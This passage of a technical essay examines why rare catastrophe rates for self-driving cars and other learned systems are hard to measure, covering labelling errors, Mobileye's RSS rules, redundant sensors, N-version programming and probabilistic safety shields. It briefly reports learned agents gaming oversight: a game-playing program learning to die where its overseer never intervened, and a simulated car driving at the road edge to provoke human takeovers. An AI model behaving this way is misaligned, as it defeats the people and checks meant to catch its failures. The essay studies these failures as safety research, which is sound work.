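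The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and current language models are much better at recognizing when a sentence describes a death. They would make fewer of these mistakes, but measuring how many they make would still require labels that are more accurate than the models.

### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose that one driving clip in a million is catastrophic and that labellers wrongly flag one harmless clip in a thousand. If $p$ is the true rate, $f$ the share of harmless clips that labellers flag and $m$ the share of catastrophic clips that they miss, the labelled rate is

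$$L = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

With these numbers, $L$ is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. It would hardly change even if there were no catastrophic clips.

A second look at the flagged clips removes most of the false alarms. In the table's example, ten of ten million clips are catastrophic, and the first labellers miss two of them. Later reviewers see only clips that are still flagged. They recognise every catastrophic clip they see, but wrongly confirm one false alarm in a thousand.

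| Stage | Catastrophic clips flagged | Harmless clips flagged | Estimated rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labelling | 8 | 10,000 | 1,001 |
| After one review | 8 | 10 | 1.8 |
| After a second review | 8 | about 0 | 0.8 |

The final estimate is 20% too low because reviewers never see the two clips that the first labellers missed. Finding them would mean searching almost ten million unflagged clips. A random check of 10,000 would have only a 0.2% chance of including either one. If that check found nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate among unflagged clips would be three in 10,000, which is 300 times the true overall rate. If the labellers had missed eight clips instead of two, the same reviews would have produced an estimate of 0.2 per million, with no sign that it was wrong.

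An analyst also can't fix the estimate by subtracting the false alarms. To estimate a rate of one in a million this way, the analyst needs to know the false-alarm rate $f$ to within about one in a million. Measuring it that precisely takes around a billion clips known to be harmless.

The first round of labels contains 10,000 false alarms and eight real catastrophes, so a classifier trained on it would mostly learn what confuses labellers. In a car, that could cause needless braking. Missed catastrophes are more dangerous for a guarantee, because they train the classifier to treat a catastrophic action as safe and remove that action from the test that should expose the mistake.

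Redwood's test set shows how much missed cases can matter. Two people labelled each snippet, and a more trusted third person settled the 391 disagreements. Suppose that half of those disagreements were about real injuries that one labeller had overlooked, that the third person was always right, and that labellers overlooked injuries independently of each other. Each labeller then missed about 4% of injuries, so both missed about four, which would count as harmless. The strict classifier might well have rejected those four, but if it accepted them all, the number of failures would be six instead of two. The true number could be higher still, because two people are likely to overlook the same subtle injury.

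### Agreement between labellers

When catastrophes are rare, high agreement between labellers is weak evidence that their labels are right, because two labellers who never flag anything agree perfectly. Redwood's labellers disagreed on only 0.39% of ordinary snippets, mainly because nearly all were obviously harmless, but there was still one disagreement for every six snippets that described an injury. They disagreed on 10.2% of the examples designed to fool the classifier.

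Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) used it for actions by language-model agents, such as deleting files or sending messages. Three people labelled each of 84 actions safe or unsafe, with 89% agreement and an alpha of 0.76. Agreement fell to 64%, with an alpha of 0.51, when people rated how well the agent's written reasoning had recognised the risk on a four-point scale. The actions were probably harder to judge than an agent's everyday work, because they were a deliberate mix of safe and unsafe and included cases on which AI judges had split, but a risk limit matters most in hard cases.

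Recent driving datasets report similar or better agreement, but they label hazards and driving behaviour, which are much more common than catastrophes. For *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026), two experienced drivers watched video, imagined themselves at the wheel and marked situations that made the car stop or change course. This produced 4,691 clips, and the drivers' labels had an intra-class correlation (another measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.87. In *DriveDNA* (2026), software labelled behaviour such as hard braking, and a human check of 240 one-minute windows agreed with 93% of the labels, excluding 12 unsure cases. Agreement was 100% for slowing down before a curve but 84% for keeping a large gap to the car in front, which is more a matter of opinion.

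Some datasets have no measure of agreement between labellers. Four undergraduates labelled the 500 Bangladeshi road images in *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), 125 each, and two of them then reviewed the whole set. Reviewing catches careless mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen a label doesn't give an independent second opinion. *BD-HazardVLM* therefore warns against treating its labels for severity and timing as a human consensus.

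Labellers also have to decide when a situation becomes dangerous. *RiskCueBench* (2026) asks for the earliest part of a video in which a person could infer an elevated risk. Three researchers labelled 60 videos separately and used their disagreements to rewrite the instructions before giving the task to crowd workers. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), labellers who were unsure when a risk began chose the later moment, so that the models being tested would not lose marks for reasonable warnings. The same choice would be wrong for training a component to block actions, because the last moments in which braking still helps might be labelled "safe".

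The same benchmark measures false alarms on 259 clips without any risk, which are what remained of 315 after removing every clip with even a marginal hazard. The filter was this strict because one mislabelled clip in a set that size would raise every model's measured false-alarm rate by about 0.4 percentage points. But marginal hazards are common on real roads and presumably cause most false alarms, so the rate on the cleaned set is likely to be lower than the rate on real roads.

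AI models can produce labels much faster than people. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), two experts summarised the risk in each driving scenario, one model drafted detailed labels, a second checked them and a third merged the corrections. Using three different models makes it less likely that they all make the same mistake. Experts spot-checked the results and had to redo 3.8% of the samples they audited. In *AURA-Eval*, a panel of five AI judges matched the human verdict on 66 of the 84 actions, or 79%. When all five judges agreed, they matched the human verdict 97% of the time.

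An error rate of a few per cent is fine for training a model to detect hazards, but it is too high for estimating how often rare catastrophes happen. If the true catastrophe rate is one in a million, a 3% rate of false alarms would be 30,000 times the true rate.

### What the labels leave out

People label the dangers they foresee. The clips in *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* centre on moments when the driver stopped or swerved, so they probably leave out hazards that the driver never noticed and avoided by luck. Before the Cruise crash, a labeller marking pull-overs as safe or unsafe would have had to imagine a person lying under the car to recognise that danger.

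When a person blocks an action, labellers also have to judge what it would have led to, without seeing the outcome. That outcome depends partly on the policy that follows, so two labellers can disagree about an action because they make different assumptions about what the car would do next, which neither can check.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. A person watching a clip may see that a manoeuvre is reckless, but nobody can tell by watching whether the risk is one in 100,000 or one in ten million. A classifier trained on such labels produces a score between 0 and 1, but the score usually can't be read as a probability of catastrophe. For example, Ziegler and colleagues chose their score limit of 0.18% by checking how strict they could be without spoiling the stories, not as a target for how often sentences contain an injury.

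Finally, labels come from the situations the old policy got into. The Road Runner program at first died in ways the overseer had seen, but then learned to die in a corner where the overseer had never had to intervene. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to label more as the program's behaviour changes. Without any extra labelling, their Pong classifier blocked every catastrophe by several other programs, including one trained to enter the forbidden zone on purpose. But the zone was a fixed strip of the screen, which is far easier to recognise than danger on a road.

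### Missed takeovers in a formal bound

A person's errors can be part of a mathematical guarantee if somebody can put a number on them. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, trained a simulated car under a human supervisor who took the wheel in dangerous situations. They make two assumptions about the supervisor. At each step, the probability that the supervisor does something unsafe after taking over is at most $\varepsilon$, and the probability of failing to take over when the car chooses an unsafe action is at most $\kappa$. Their proof leads to

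$$V \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon + \kappa + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}K\right].$$

Here $V$ is the expected number of failures, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and $K$ measures how wide a range of actions the supervisor tolerates. The published theorem has $\varepsilon^2$ in the last term, but the preceding line of the proof supports only $\varepsilon$.

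Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so the factor in front is 100, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a takeover adds 0.1 expected failures. The exponent also affects the bound. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000 and $K$ is 1, the whole bound is 0.2 with the corrected term and 0.1 with the published one.

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the bound covers roughly the next 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second. Mobileye's target of $10^{-9}$ deaths an hour allows $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ deaths in ten seconds, so $\kappa$ would have to be below $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$, or about one missed takeover in 36 trillion. Nobody could show that a person is that reliable, because by the rule of three it would take more than 100 trillion dangerous actions without a miss.

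The bound is this strict because it counts the full $\kappa$ at every step, as if the car were always about to do something dangerous. Suppose instead that the car chooses a dangerous action once in 100,000 steps and the supervisor misses one in a thousand of those. Missed takeovers then cause one failure in 100 million steps, a rate 100,000 times lower than $\kappa$. But to use this lower rate, a developer has to know how often the car chooses dangerous actions, which is the original problem of estimating a rare event.

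In the experiment, the car had about 30 safety violations during training, or roughly one per thousand steps if training lasted the 30,000 steps that the team reports. The supervisor drove for about a quarter of those steps. Methods without a supervisor had around a hundred times as many violations, so supervision helped, but the violation rate was still far higher than a guarantee for real roads would allow.

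Assuming a constant $\kappa$ is also optimistic, because the car's behaviour affects how hard the supervisor has to work. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for causing takeovers, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road so that the person would take the wheel. The whole session lasted about 65 minutes, and they warn that long supervision exhausts people. A miss rate measured in the first hour may therefore underestimate the miss rate in the eighth.

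## Mobileye's formal driving rules and the perception errors they depend on

Huang and colleagues' bound depends on a rate of missed takeovers that nobody could measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye tried to avoid using such rates in a car's driving decisions. Their method, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), sets rules about distance, speed and right of way. They prove that a car that follows the rules will not cause a crash, provided that other road users stay within stated limits. The rules contain no probabilities, so a car can check them in an instant. But applying them requires the positions of everything around the car, which its sensors sometimes get wrong.

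RSS is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under RSS, a driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. The driver must also take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

### The safe following distance

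The simplest rule is about following another car. Suppose the car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it speeds up during that time. To avoid a collision, it needs a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\text{own}}$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $a_{\text{front}}$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

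For example, let both cars travel at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), with a response time of half a second and a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The safe distance then depends heavily on the two braking rates:

| Rear car brakes at least at (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most at (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 55 m |
| 8 | 8 | 19 m |
| 5 | 10 | 66 m |
| 5 | no limit | 111 m |

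The last row assumes the front car can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. Even 45 metres is more than many drivers keep at this speed on a highway. The gap could be shorter if the rear car were guaranteed to brake harder, as in the second row, but that guarantee would have to hold on a wet road too.

### Why a compliant car does not hit the car in front

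When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make what RSS calls the *proper response*. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate beyond the limit. After that it must brake at the required rate or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped and the distance is still unsafe, it must stay stopped.

The proof is by induction over time. A compliant car starts driving only when the distance is safe. It can't collide while the distance stays safe, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it shrank to zero. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to succeed, even if the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume. The response ends without a collision, with either a safe gap or the rear car stopped. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment.

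The risk of a single action depends on what the car does afterward. RSS addresses this in its proof by specifying the emergency response in advance. Engineers can then change how the car chooses lanes or speeds without redoing the proof, as long as the software still obeys the limits.

The rules for other situations follow the same pattern. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways. A car following the rules works out its limits for each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest. This takes much less computation than planning for all the vehicles together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that the limits never contradict one another. A rule to speed up when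 someone approaches fast from behind, for instance, could conflict with the rule to brake for the car in front.

If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. On real roads, where some users break them, the proof covers only crashes that the car causes.

### What the car may assume about other people

A car that complies with RSS can still kill somebody. Suppose it approaches a crossing with a green light while a pedestrian waits on the pavement at a red one. The car is allowed to assume that the pedestrian will stay there, so it doesn't have to slow down. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, but the death still counts towards the catastrophe rate.

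RSS makes similar assumptions about people the car can't see. A child may be standing behind a parked car, and a self-driving car that had to plan for the child running out at any speed could hardly drive down a residential street. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden pedestrians will not suddenly enter its path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the speed and braking limits that cars may assume, because those limits determine how much risk society accepts to keep traffic moving.

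Choosing those limits requires estimating how often cars exceed them. In an invented example, the car in front brakes harder than the assumed limit once in 100,000 hours, and one in 100 of these events kills someone. That gives $10^{-7}$ deaths an hour, 100 times Mobileye's target of $10^{-9}$, even though the car behind never breaks a rule. In the first row of the table, a rear car that does only what the rules require hits the front car at about 38 km/h if the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8.

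Still, RSS replaces a hard estimate with an easier one. Very hard braking is more common than fatal crashes, and analysts can measure it in recordings of ordinary traffic. They could choose a braking limit that drivers exceed as rarely as the target requires, though for a target as low as $10^{-9}$ they would again have to extrapolate from limited data.

### Choices a tenth of a second apart

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explain why they don't learn the value of each small driving decision directly. In their example, a car on an empty road must change lanes to reach an exit 200 metres ahead. Starting to move over now is slightly better than starting a tenth of a second later, but the two choices have almost the same long-term value. The noise from errors in the learned estimate and in the car's measurements can easily be larger than this difference. A program that learns from such small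 differences learns extremely slowly.

Their argument is about learning to drive well, including comfort and progress towards the exit, but it also applies to estimating crash risk. If waiting a tenth of a second changes the risk by 1%, an estimator has to be accurate to about 1% to tell reliably whether waiting is safer. The estimates from near misses and simulations were often wrong by a factor of two or much more. The comparison is easier if the same error affects both estimates equally, because it cancels out, but the errors may not be equal.

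The argument is weakest in emergencies. For the car with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, a short delay in braking decided whether it hit the pedestrian, and a difference that large could show up even in a noisy estimate. The problem is worst when each choice hardly matters, although many such choices in a row can add up to a serious mistake.

Mobileye's solution is to compare whole manoeuvres, such as following the car ahead or overtaking the one on the left. Each lasts perhaps ten seconds, so the differences between them are larger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count about $10^4$ possible manoeuvres. Searching through sequences of small steps would be far slower, because 100 combinations of steering and braking every tenth of a second give $10^{20}$ sequences for a single second. The car still reconsiders its choice every tenth of a second, and the RSS rules limit what it may do.

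### Judging sensors by the decisions they lead to

The car gets both speeds in the distance formula from its sensors, along with the actual gap that it compares with the result. In the first row of the table, if the car overestimates the speed of the vehicle ahead by 2 metres a second, it calculates a safe distance of 47 metres instead of 55. If it doesn't detect the vehicle at all, it doesn't calculate a safe distance.

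Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose judging a sensing system by how much its errors worsen the car's decisions. Let $s$ be the true scene, $\hat s$ the scene that the sensing system reports, and $\pi(\hat s)$ the action the car takes on the basis of that report. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the long-term value of action $a$ in the true scene. The system is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if

$$\Pr\big[\,Q(s,\pi(\hat s)) \ge Q(s,\pi(s)) - \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

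In other words, acting on the report is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than acting on the truth, except in a share $\delta$ of cases. The term comes from the theory of machine learning. An error that doesn't affect the decision, such as the wrong colour for a traffic light in another lane, doesn't count under this definition.

But small errors can matter a great deal. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second misjudges the position of a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead by 5 metres. The error is only about 3% of the distance, but it may place the vehicle on the roadside when it is in the car's lane. The car then keeps going when it should be braking at 3 metres per second squared. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane.

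The PAC definition is meant to ensure a comfortable ride and is too weak to ensure safety by itself. A car that makes ten decisions a second and fails on one in a million of them fails every 28 hours. Most of those failures would be harmless, since the car senses its surroundings again a tenth of a second later, but the definition doesn't distinguish them from fatal ones.

The probability also depends on which scenes are in the test data. Mobileye proposes using recordings of human drivers, because it can reuse them to test every new version of the sensing software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the car's driving style hardly changes what its sensors record. This is reasonable for most scenes, since a cyclist looks much the same whoever is driving, but the recordings would contain very few scenes like the one after the Cruise crash.

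### Three subsystems and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider two kinds of sensing error that affect safety: a *miss*, in which the system treats a dangerous situation as safe, and a *ghost*, in which it treats a safe situation as dangerous. A ghost can make the car brake hard in front of another vehicle. They want the two errors combined to happen less than once in a billion hours of driving. Testing one system to that standard would require recording the driving of more than three million cars for a year.

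They propose building three subsystems that use different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar. Each judges separately whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. A miss then requires at least two subsystems to miss the same danger. Suppose each subsystem has a miss in a given hour with a probability of at most $p$, and likewise for a ghost. Suppose also that any two subsystems make the same kind of error together at most $c$ times as often as they would if their errors were independent. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so by the union bound

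$$\Pr(\text{miss or ghost}) \le 6cp^2.$$

If the errors are independent, $c$ is 1, and $p$ can be as high as $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$. By the rule of three, showing that $p is no higher than this takes about 230,000 hours without an error, which is consistent with Mobileye's claim that on the order of $10^5$ hours of data are enough. At a typical 300 hours of driving a year, fewer than a thousand cars could record that much in about a year.

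Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the amount of data as $10^5$ hours in one place and $10^5$ "examples" in another. The difference matters because if an example were a single decision, an error rate of one in a billion decisions would mean one error every 28,000 hours, which is far more frequent than the target.

But the biggest weakness is the assumption about $c$. Take a simpler system that has two subsystems and fails only when both fail. If each fails in a given hour with a probability of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of about $10^{-9}$. Now suppose that some failures have a common cause, such as an object that neither subsystem can recognise:

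| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | just below |
| 1 in 33,000 | $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | about twice |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 31 times |
| 1 in 100 | $3.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | 300 times |

In the last row, almost all the joint failures come from the 1% of each subsystem's failures that are not independent of the other's.

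Testing would probably not reveal the problem. In 100,000 hours, each subsystem would fail about three times, and there would be a 97% chance of seeing no common failure. Ruling out a joint rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ takes about ten million hours. If 1% of failures still had a common cause, making the subsystems more reliable would lower the joint rate only in proportion. Each subsystem would then have to fail no more than once in ten million hours to meet the target, and showing that would take 30 million hours of data.

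Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, made the same objection to redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), 26 years before the Mobileye paper. In their example, three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. After 100 years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ an hour, but the true rate would be about 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli see no way to solve this by experiment, because the formula for the system's failure rate includes the joint failure rate, which is as hard to measure as the failure rate of the whole system.

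Mobileye argues from physics that the sensors' errors are nearly independent. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, which don't usually trouble a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera is likely to miss objects, while lidar may report ghosts because its light reflects off particles in the air. Since the vote counts misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not add up to a majority. A subsystem that has trouble in fog can also slow the car, which makes any false emergency stop less dangerous.

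These are good reasons to expect fewer common failures than with three identical cameras, but they do not show that the share is below one in 33,000. They cover known problems with each type of sensor, but a common failure could also come from something unusual in the scene, an error in the map or a software mistake that several teams made.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The classic evidence on independence comes from ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from the same specification. The programs analysed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the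 experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases. Of the programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than the average, though many never failed together. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on all of those cases. Independent failures would have coincided about 0.3 times, so Mobileye's $c$ would be around 1,000 for this pair.

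In the published counts, a single program failed on about 700 of the million cases on average, while at least two of three randomly picked programs failed together on about 37. A vote among three programs would therefore have been about 19 times as reliable as one program. If failures had been independent, it would have been over 600 times as reliable, so anyone who assumed independence would have overestimated the vote's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

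The students made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people tend to go wrong in the same places.

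Supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting it. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson caution that the experiment covered one small problem, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the result may not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding. They also point out that such experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones, because the joint failures would be too rare to observe.

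A camera and a radar differ more than two student programs do, so the factor of ten does not apply to cars. But the experiment shows that we can't assume errors are independent just because systems were developed separately. The question is topical again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. Versions from the same model could well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

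### A guard that relies on the same perception

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the problem to RSS. They distinguish a car's record of what is around it from its model of how those things move. Engineers can write and verify a model such as RSS by hand, but in most self-driving cars, machine-learned software produces the record. An RSS guard that checks the main system's decisions against the same record has no protection against errors in that record. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the main system plans a path through her and the guard approves it.

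A guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area needs only the drone's position, which a conventional navigation system can supply. But a car's guard has to recognise other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs, and engineers don't know how to do that well without machine learning.

The guard could have its own sensors or perception software. Its task could be simpler than the main system's, because it would only need to detect an object and keep a cautious distance from it, without identifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to improve safety, but they see no feasible way to validate that the two systems fail independently. Engineers can gain modest confidence in independence and can find signs that it is absent. The hardest cases are likely to make both systems fail. Bloomfield and Rushby give the Cruise crash as an example, and doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian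 thrown under the wheels.

The software that combines results from several working sensors can also fail. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the lidar 0.4 seconds later. But the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, and switched between sensors according to a priority scheme. It never correctly predicted her path. Mobileye's vote avoids that scheme because each subsystem assesses the danger separately, but a subsystem that keeps reclassifying an object could still misjudge the object's path. Better methods of combining sensor data are now in use, though Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to guarantee their behaviour.

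They recommend adding a simple emergency system that uses no machine learning, like those in nuclear power plants. A nuclear plant has a normal control system, a second system that keeps it within safe limits, and a shutdown system built to the highest standard. In a car, the emergency system might brake for any obstacle ahead. It would be crude, and might stop hard for a cardboard box that the main system had correctly decided to drive over. A separate guard with learned perception could change lanes earlier, so that the emergency system rarely has to act.

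The emergency system would also miss many dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current automatic brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. Suppose the main system and the guard fail together at the rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ an hour from the earlier example, and the emergency system prevents nine in ten of the resulting crashes. The remaining rate of $3 \times 10^{-8}$ an hour is still 30 times Mobileye's target. To achieve even that, the emergency system would have to prevent nine in ten crashes from dangers that both other systems had missed, and tests on ordinary obstacles don't measure whether it can.

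## Safety filters that block actions by estimated risk

Mobileye's rules contain no probabilities, but other researchers have built safety filters, or *shields*, that estimate the risk of each action a system proposes and block it if the estimate is above a limit. Engineers can add a shield to a trained policy without understanding how the policy chooses actions, because the shield checks only the actions themselves. Shields can come with guarantees that hold within a mathematical model of the world. In the real world, small errors in the model add up over many steps, and a system that searches for permitted actions tends to find the ones whose risk the shield underestimates.

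### Calculating the lowest achievable risk

A probabilistic shield uses a Markov decision process, like the one behind ACAS X but with disasters in place of penalties. Engineers mark some of the states as disasters, and a program calculates the lowest achievable probability of disaster after each action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $P$ again gives the probability of each next state, and $V$ is 1 in a disaster state.

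For example, suppose a drone is flying down a corridor, and its lowest achievable risk of crashing once it is close to the wall is 5%. Flying down the middle has a 1% chance of a gust pushing the drone close to the wall and otherwise carries no risk, so $Q$ is $0.01 \times 0.05$, or 0.05%. Flying along the wall has a 0.2% chance of an immediate crash and otherwise leaves the drone close to the wall, so $Q$ is about 5.2%. A shield with a 1% limit allows the drone to fly down the middle but blocks it from flying along the wall.

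The calculation assumes that the drone acts as safely as possible afterwards. If its actual policy is less safe, the action's true risk is higher than $Q$.

### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute limit permits an action if $Q(s,a)$ is at most some fixed number $\lambda$. A relative limit compares the action with the safest one available and permits it if, say, its risk is at most twice as high. The table shows both kinds for two actions in three invented situations:

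| Risk of the safest action | Risk of the other action | Absolute limit of 1% permits | Relative limit of twice the lowest risk permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | both | the safest only |
| 0.8% | 1.5% | the safest only | both |
| 30% | 55% | neither | both |

The relative limit always permits at least one action, but it is stricter when there is little danger than in an emergency. If the safest action has no risk, the limit blocks every action that has any.

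Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that a relative limit gives no guarantee for a whole journey, because even the safest action in a state may be very dangerous. They prove that an absolute limit does give one. If the system starts in a safe state, always perceives its state correctly and always has a permitted action, the probability of disaster within $n$ steps is at most

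$$1-(1-\lambda)^n.$$

For small limits this is nearly $n\lambda$, as in the union bound. The guarantee is weak unless $\lambda$ is tiny. The strictest limit in the experiments was 10%, which gives a bound of 96% after 30 steps.

The condition that the system always has a permitted action can also fail. A shield that calculates risk only five steps ahead may let a car enter a lane blocked six steps ahead, and by the time the calculation includes the obstacle, every action may exceed the limit. Scarbro and colleagues call such a state *stuck* and suggest that a system with a human operator could hand over control when it reaches one. That works for an aircraft taxiing slowly, but a car at speed would need a fallback manoeuvre with its own risk.

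### Keeping an account of past risks

Checking each action separately can let the total risk exceed its limit, even if every calculation is exact. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example that amounts to a journey in three stages. In each of the first two, the system can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of disaster or a route with no risk. The third stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. If the limit for the whole journey is 20%, the system can take one shortcut, for a total risk of 19%, but not both, which would bring it to 27.1%. A shield that uses only the current state permits both, because at each stage it calculates that taking the shortcut and then the safest remaining route carries a 19% risk, and it leaves out any risk already taken.

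One remedy is to make the limit depend on the risk already taken. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) divides the remaining risk budget equally among the steps left. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 a step. If the car uses none of the budget in the first 50 steps, the limit rises to 0.2. The limit also tightens when traffic is dense or changes suddenly.

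In four simulated driving tasks, this shield cut the average collision rate of a learned policy from 0.0822 to 0.0069, which is still far too high for a real car. The budget also covers how close the car gets to other vehicles, so staying within it does not bound the probability of a crash. Tomashevskiy's proof that the total stays within the budget assumes that these costs are accurate and that some action always meets the limit. The second assumption is most doubtful after a dangerous stretch, when the car has used most of its budget.

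### The trade-off between safety and permissiveness

An ideal shield would keep every policy within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are situations with only five states in which no shield can do both, even one with a complete record of the past.

The proof uses a simple example. The system ends up in one of two places with equal probability. In each place, one action is harmless and the other is certain to cause a disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that would take the disastrous action in only one place, whichever place it is, meets the limit exactly. A policy that would take it in both has a 100% chance of disaster.

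Suppose the system is in the first of the two places and proposes the disastrous action. Whether its policy meets the limit depends on what it would have done in the second, which the shield can't observe. A shield that permits the disastrous action in both places isn't safe, but one that blocks it in either place interferes with a policy that met the limit.

A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the places the system didn't visit. It is safe, but in the experiments it blocked about as much as a shield that permits only the safest actions. An optimistic shield assumes the best, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues recommend a third kind, which sets in advance where to permit risk. In the example, it could permit the disastrous action at the first place and always block it at the second.

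A program builds such a shield from a log of proposed actions. It goes through the log and permits each action if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. The order matters because permitting an unimportant action early can leave too little of the allowed risk to permit a more important one later.

The shield can also learn while the system runs, but it must wait until an episode ends to add permissions. If it added them immediately, it would permit the disastrous action in whichever place the system had reached, because allowing it only there keeps the risk within the limit. On another run, it would permit the action in the other place for the same reason, and the total risk would be 100%.

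Heck and colleagues compared these shields in small simulated tasks. The table shows the probability of disaster for a policy trained without regard to safety. The figures in brackets are the share of the policy's actions that each shield permitted. The relative limit here permits actions whose risk is at most a fixed amount above that of the safest available action.

| Task and limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Relative limit | Built from logs |
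|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

The relative limit blocked essentially nothing in the first two tasks, and in one of them the risk was well over the allowed level. In the third task, it kept risk within the allowed level and permitted more actions than the shield built from logs, but engineers couldn't have relied on this beforehand. The shield built from logs kept risk within the allowed level in every test.

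The shields were fast enough. The slowest handled about 700 checks a second in the simulator, and the largest task had about 87,000 states. But the lowest limit was 1%, far above the risks that matter for cars, and the guarantee requires an exact model of the world. A driving shield would need a model of other people, such as the pedestrian model that *Towards Responsible AI* uses for a simulated self-parking car.

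### How a small model error grows

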